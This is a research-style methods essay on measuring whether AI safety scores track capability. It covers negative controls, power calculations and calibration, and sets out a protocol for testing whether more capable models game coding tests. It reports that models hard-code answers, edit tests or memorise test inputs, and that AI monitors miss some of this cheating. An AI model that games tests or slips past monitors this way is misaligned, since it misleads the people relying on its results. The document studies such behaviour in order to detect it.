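
Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Short term exposure to air pollution and mortality in the US*, studied more than 3 million deaths in seven states. An increase of 10 parts per billion in ozone predicted 0.20% more deaths. The same increase on the following day, which served as the control exposure, predicted 0.19% more. Subtracting the second figure from the first, which assumes equal confounding on both days, gave a corrected effect of 0.00% (95% interval −0.26% to 0.27%). Another correction, which also used deaths from a liver disease as a control outcome, gave 0.30%. The conclusion about ozone therefore depends on which assumptions are right.

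A developer's next model could play the role of tomorrow's ozone. Its capability should not affect how the earlier model behaved, but both models depend on the developer's budget, staff and attitude to safety. The regression would be

safety score = α + β × (model's capability) + φ × (next model's capability) + γ × (release date) + noise

Among equally capable models that different developers released at the same time, φ is positive if developers with stronger next models tend to have safer current ones. In that case, something about the developers probably explains part of the link between capability and safety.

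This control can give false alarms. A developer may use an unreleased model to train a smaller one that it releases first, so the "next" model affects the one released before it. A developer that finds its model unsafe may also delay or retrain the next, so safety affects later capability. Researchers could reduce these problems by checking when each model was trained and excluding pairs with shared training.

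Measurement error causes false alarms too, because the next model's score adds information about the current model's true capability that the current score misses. Suppose capability does affect safety, with a correlation of 0.5 and no confounding. If consecutive models' true capabilities correlate at 0.8 and the capability score has a reliability of 0.8, then φ is 0.12 and β is 0.37 on standardised scores. A small positive φ is therefore weak evidence of confounding.

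The method also excludes each developer's newest model and requires sensible pairs, such as a small model and the next small model. It is best used as a warning, not to correct the size of an effect.

### How many models does a test need?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The number 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. Rank correlations need slightly more models.

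The formula assumes independent models. When each developer contributes m models, a common approximation multiplies the squared term by

1 + (m − 1) × a × b

where a is the share of the variation in capability that lies between developers and b is the same share for the part of the safety score that capability does not explain. With five models per developer and half of each variation between developers, this factor is 2.

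| True correlation | Independent models needed | Models needed with a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 167 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 36 |

A value of 0.5 for b is realistic. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks and 57% for jailbreak safety. Researchers have more control over a. If every developer contributes both small and large models, a is close to zero and sharing a developer weakens the test only slightly. A panel of flagship models lacks this mix of sizes, so a may be higher.

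An unreliable safety score also raises the number of models needed. The blackmail and leaking halves of the misconduct test agree only moderately, so the combined score has a reliability of 0.70. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.5 between misconduct and capability would appear as 0.42, and detecting it would take 43 independent models instead of 29.

Comparing a correlation with a control usually takes even more models. Under Meng and colleagues' test, distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.2 takes about 104 independent models if the two safety scores correlate at 0.3, but only 48 if they correlate at 0.7. A neutral task that closely resembles the main one therefore requires fewer models and is more convincing.

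### Calibrating a correlation

Empirical calibration, which uses many controls to estimate the likely bias, also works on correlations. Suppose capability correlates with a safety score at 0.45 across 40 independent models. On Fisher's z scale, described above, this is 0.485, with a standard error of 1/√37 = 0.164. The correlation is therefore 2.95 standard errors from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.003.

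Now suppose the researchers also have a set of control outcomes that capability should not affect. Their correlations with capability centre on 0.25, or 0.255 on the Fisher scale, with a standard deviation of 0.15 beyond sampling error. The calibrated statistic is

(0.485 − 0.255) / √(0.15² + 0.164²) = 1.03

and the p-value is about 0.30. Ordinary bias could easily have produced the result.

A single control might not have revealed the problem. With 40 models, a correlation of 0.25 has a p-value of 0.12, so many researchers would have counted it as a pass. To support the claim, the researchers would need a design with less bias, because even with an unlimited number of models, the statistic would rise only to 0.229/0.15 = 1.53, for a p-value of 0.13.

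In medicine, estimates for negative controls often centre away from zero. In *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, a study of antibiotics, exposures that should have had no effect appeared to raise the risk by 18% to 31% on average, depending on the database. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* used 22 control outcomes. Ten were statistically significant before calibration and none were afterwards. The typical bias was only about 6%, but even a small bias can be significant in a very large study.

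Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) tested empirical calibration on simulated data in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*. Calibration made 95% intervals contain the true effect more often under most kinds of bias, but it did not consistently move the estimate closer to that effect. It helped most with unmeasured confounding, and only a little when the controls were unsuitable.

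Model panels add a difficulty, because most suitable control outcomes have no natural direction. For a coding test, a control might be how often a model writes comments or prefers one of two equally good variable names. Developers' training affects such habits, while capability should matter little. But measuring fewer comments instead of more would reverse the sign, so the average of 0.25 would depend on arbitrary choices. Where there is a reason to choose a direction, such as what developers are trying to encourage, researchers should fix it in advance. Otherwise they should assume an average of zero and include the whole 0.25 in the spread, which gives a p-value of 0.15.

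The controls also come from the same 40 models, so an unusual panel shifts all of them together. Ten measures of commenting style would contain little more information than one. Schuemie recommends controls that are as independent as possible. Bots and colleagues note that the original calibration paper used 37 controls in one example and 67 in another. A model panel will probably have far fewer controls, so the estimate of the bias will be rough.

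### Is any task unaffected by capability?

One objection to all of these designs is that capability affects every AI task. A more capable model reads instructions more carefully and makes fewer slips, even when choosing variable names. No control would then have an expected correlation of exactly zero.

This is a good objection to treating any association in a control as proof of bias. But a comparison of sizes can replace the expected zero. Suppose skill and willingness both affect how much misbehaviour rises with capability, while only skill affects a neutral task. In the simplest case,

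slope for misbehaviour − slope for neutral task = effect of willingness + (effect of skill on misbehaviour − effect of skill on neutral task)

If skill matters at least as much for the neutral task, the part in brackets is zero or negative. Any positive difference between the slopes must then come from willingness, and it may understate the effect. Capability can therefore affect the neutral task, as long as researchers have a good argument that skill matters at least as much for that task. If the neutral task has the steeper slope, the comparison is inconclusive.

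The slopes should be in a common unit, such as percentage points of success per step in capability. Correlations can differ only because one test is noisier or has more models near its maximum score. When misbehaviour requires both willingness and skill, the two multiply, so researchers should compare ratios instead of differences.

How a study calculates uncertainty also matters, because treating models from the same developer as independent can make a result look more certain than it is. In Wang and colleagues' data, AgentHarm safety predicted jailbreak safety better than it predicted avoiding misconduct, with a difference in correlation of 0.59. Resampling individual models gave an interval from 0.07 to 1.10, but resampling whole developers lowered the bottom of the interval to 0.00.

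### A protocol: do more capable models game coding tests more often?

The existing studies disagree. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on impossible problems, but they tested only eight models. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time, and a decline with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. They could not rule out that cheating had moved to problems harder than those in their benchmark. In Roth and colleagues' games, the rank correlation between hacking and winning honestly is +0.22 across 12 models, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to +0.7.

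Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, report the opposite trend to Zhong and colleagues. Their agents built software such as databases and compilers. Visible tests checked features one at a time, and hidden tests combined them. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

and found smaller gaps in more capable models. But nearly every model passed almost all of the visible tests, so the gap is close to 1 minus the hidden-test score. It would shrink with capability even if no model ever cheated, because weaker programmers build software whose parts do not work together. Some agents did cheat, including one whose "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The gap does not separate such cases from honest failures.

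The claim is that more capable models are more willing to game tests. The main rival hypothesis is that all models are equally willing, but more capable ones are better at it.

**Tasks and controls.** Each of 80 problems has four versions:

1. *Ordinary.* The tests are correct. This measures honest ability.
2. *Impossible.* One test contradicts the written task, and the instructions are to follow the written task. Researchers count both attempts to cheat and successes.
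3. *Authorised.* The test is wrong in the same way, but the user points this out and asks the model to make it pass anyway. This takes nearly the same skill, with no misconduct.
4. *Harmless conflict.* The tests are correct, but a style guide and an example disagree about variable names, and the instructions are to follow the style guide. This measures confusion over conflicting instructions.

In a separate run, each model also has to identify which test is wrong, since a weak model may fail to cheat only because it never noticed the contradiction.

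Impossible problems are worth building because cheating on ordinary ones can be too rare to study. In Gabor and colleagues' data, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on 4 of 9 problems whose tests were ambiguous or wrong, but on only 1 of the other 145. Researchers should check that a correct program and an unchanged one both fail each altered test. This check led Zhong and colleagues to remove 8.8% of one set of altered SWE-bench problems and 3.4% of another.

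Half of the problems should be new and half public, at several levels of difficulty. Researchers can then repeat the analysis on problems that each model solves about half the time, which gives weak and strong models a similar temptation. They should choose those problems using separate runs, because a lucky run could otherwise make a hard problem look suitable.

Evaluations should count attempts to cheat as well as successes, because Claude Code sometimes hard-coded answers in Gabor and colleagues' study and still failed the visible tests. The software should also leave every method of cheating open. In one set of Zhong and colleagues' problems, Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, so making the tests read-only would change the ranking of developers.

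AI monitors can count attempts to cheat, but they miss some. In Zhong and colleagues' study, they caught 86% to 89% of cheating on simpler problems and 42% to 65% on SWE-bench problems. A model can pass an impossible problem only by cheating, so researchers can use these passes to measure how much cheating the monitor misses for each model. People should also review a sample of the failed runs, where cheating may be harder to recognise.

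**Sample.** The first panel has 48 models, with four from each of 12 developers, including both small and large ones. Wang and colleagues' expanded panel had 41 models from 12 developers, so 48 is ambitious but possible. If a third of the variation in capability and half of the remaining variation in cheating lie between developers, the panel has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.47. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.2 would take about 70 models, even if the two tests correlate at 0.7. The second panel is the next 24 models that meet the same rules.

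The four versions and the search for the wrong test require 400 runs per model, or 19,200 for the first panel. At an assumed average of $1 per run, the panel would cost $19,200, mostly for the controls. Using fewer problems would save money with little loss of precision. AgentHarm's 44 tasks already have a reliability of 0.96, so doubling them would raise an observed correlation of 0.49 only to about 0.495. Adding models helps more, but a larger budget cannot increase the number of independent developers. Writing new problems and reviewing transcripts also takes skilled people's time.

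**Analysis.** Before collecting data, the researchers register the following steps:

1. Correlate capability with the rate of attempted cheating, and calculate the interval by resampling whole developers.
2. Compare the slope for attempts with the slopes for authorised success, finding the wrong test and the harmless conflict, using the same resamples.
3. Repeat the first step within developers, and add each developer's next model as a control.
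4. Repeat it for new and public problems, and for each combination of grader and test software.
5. Calibrate the main correlation with about ten coding habits.
6. Repeat the first two steps on the second panel alone.

The capability score should come from benchmarks that share no problems with the study.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models are more willing to cheat | Attempts rise with capability, and more steeply than the skill controls | Attempts stay flat or fall among models that can find the wrong test |
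| Capable models are better at cheating | Successful cheating and authorised success rise together | Attempts rise clearly more than every skill control |
| Developer or release date | The slope shrinks within developers, and the next model's capability also predicts cheating | A similar slope within most developers, after adjusting for date |
| Method effect | The trend depends on the grader or test software | A similar slope in every combination |
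| Problems seen in training | The trend appears mainly on public problems | An equally steep slope on new problems |
| Chance | The trend disappears in the second panel | The same sign again, with an interval that excludes zero |

More than one explanation may be partly right. If attempts and authorised success both rise, but attempts rise more, skill and willingness probably both contribute. An interval that includes both zero and a large effect does not rule out either, so the researchers should also register the smallest slope they would consider important.

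Even a result that passes every check would come from models that differ in more than capability. A stronger test would train models of several sizes on the same data with the same methods, then run the four versions on each. Training them would cost far more than testing existing models, so it makes sense to start with existing models.
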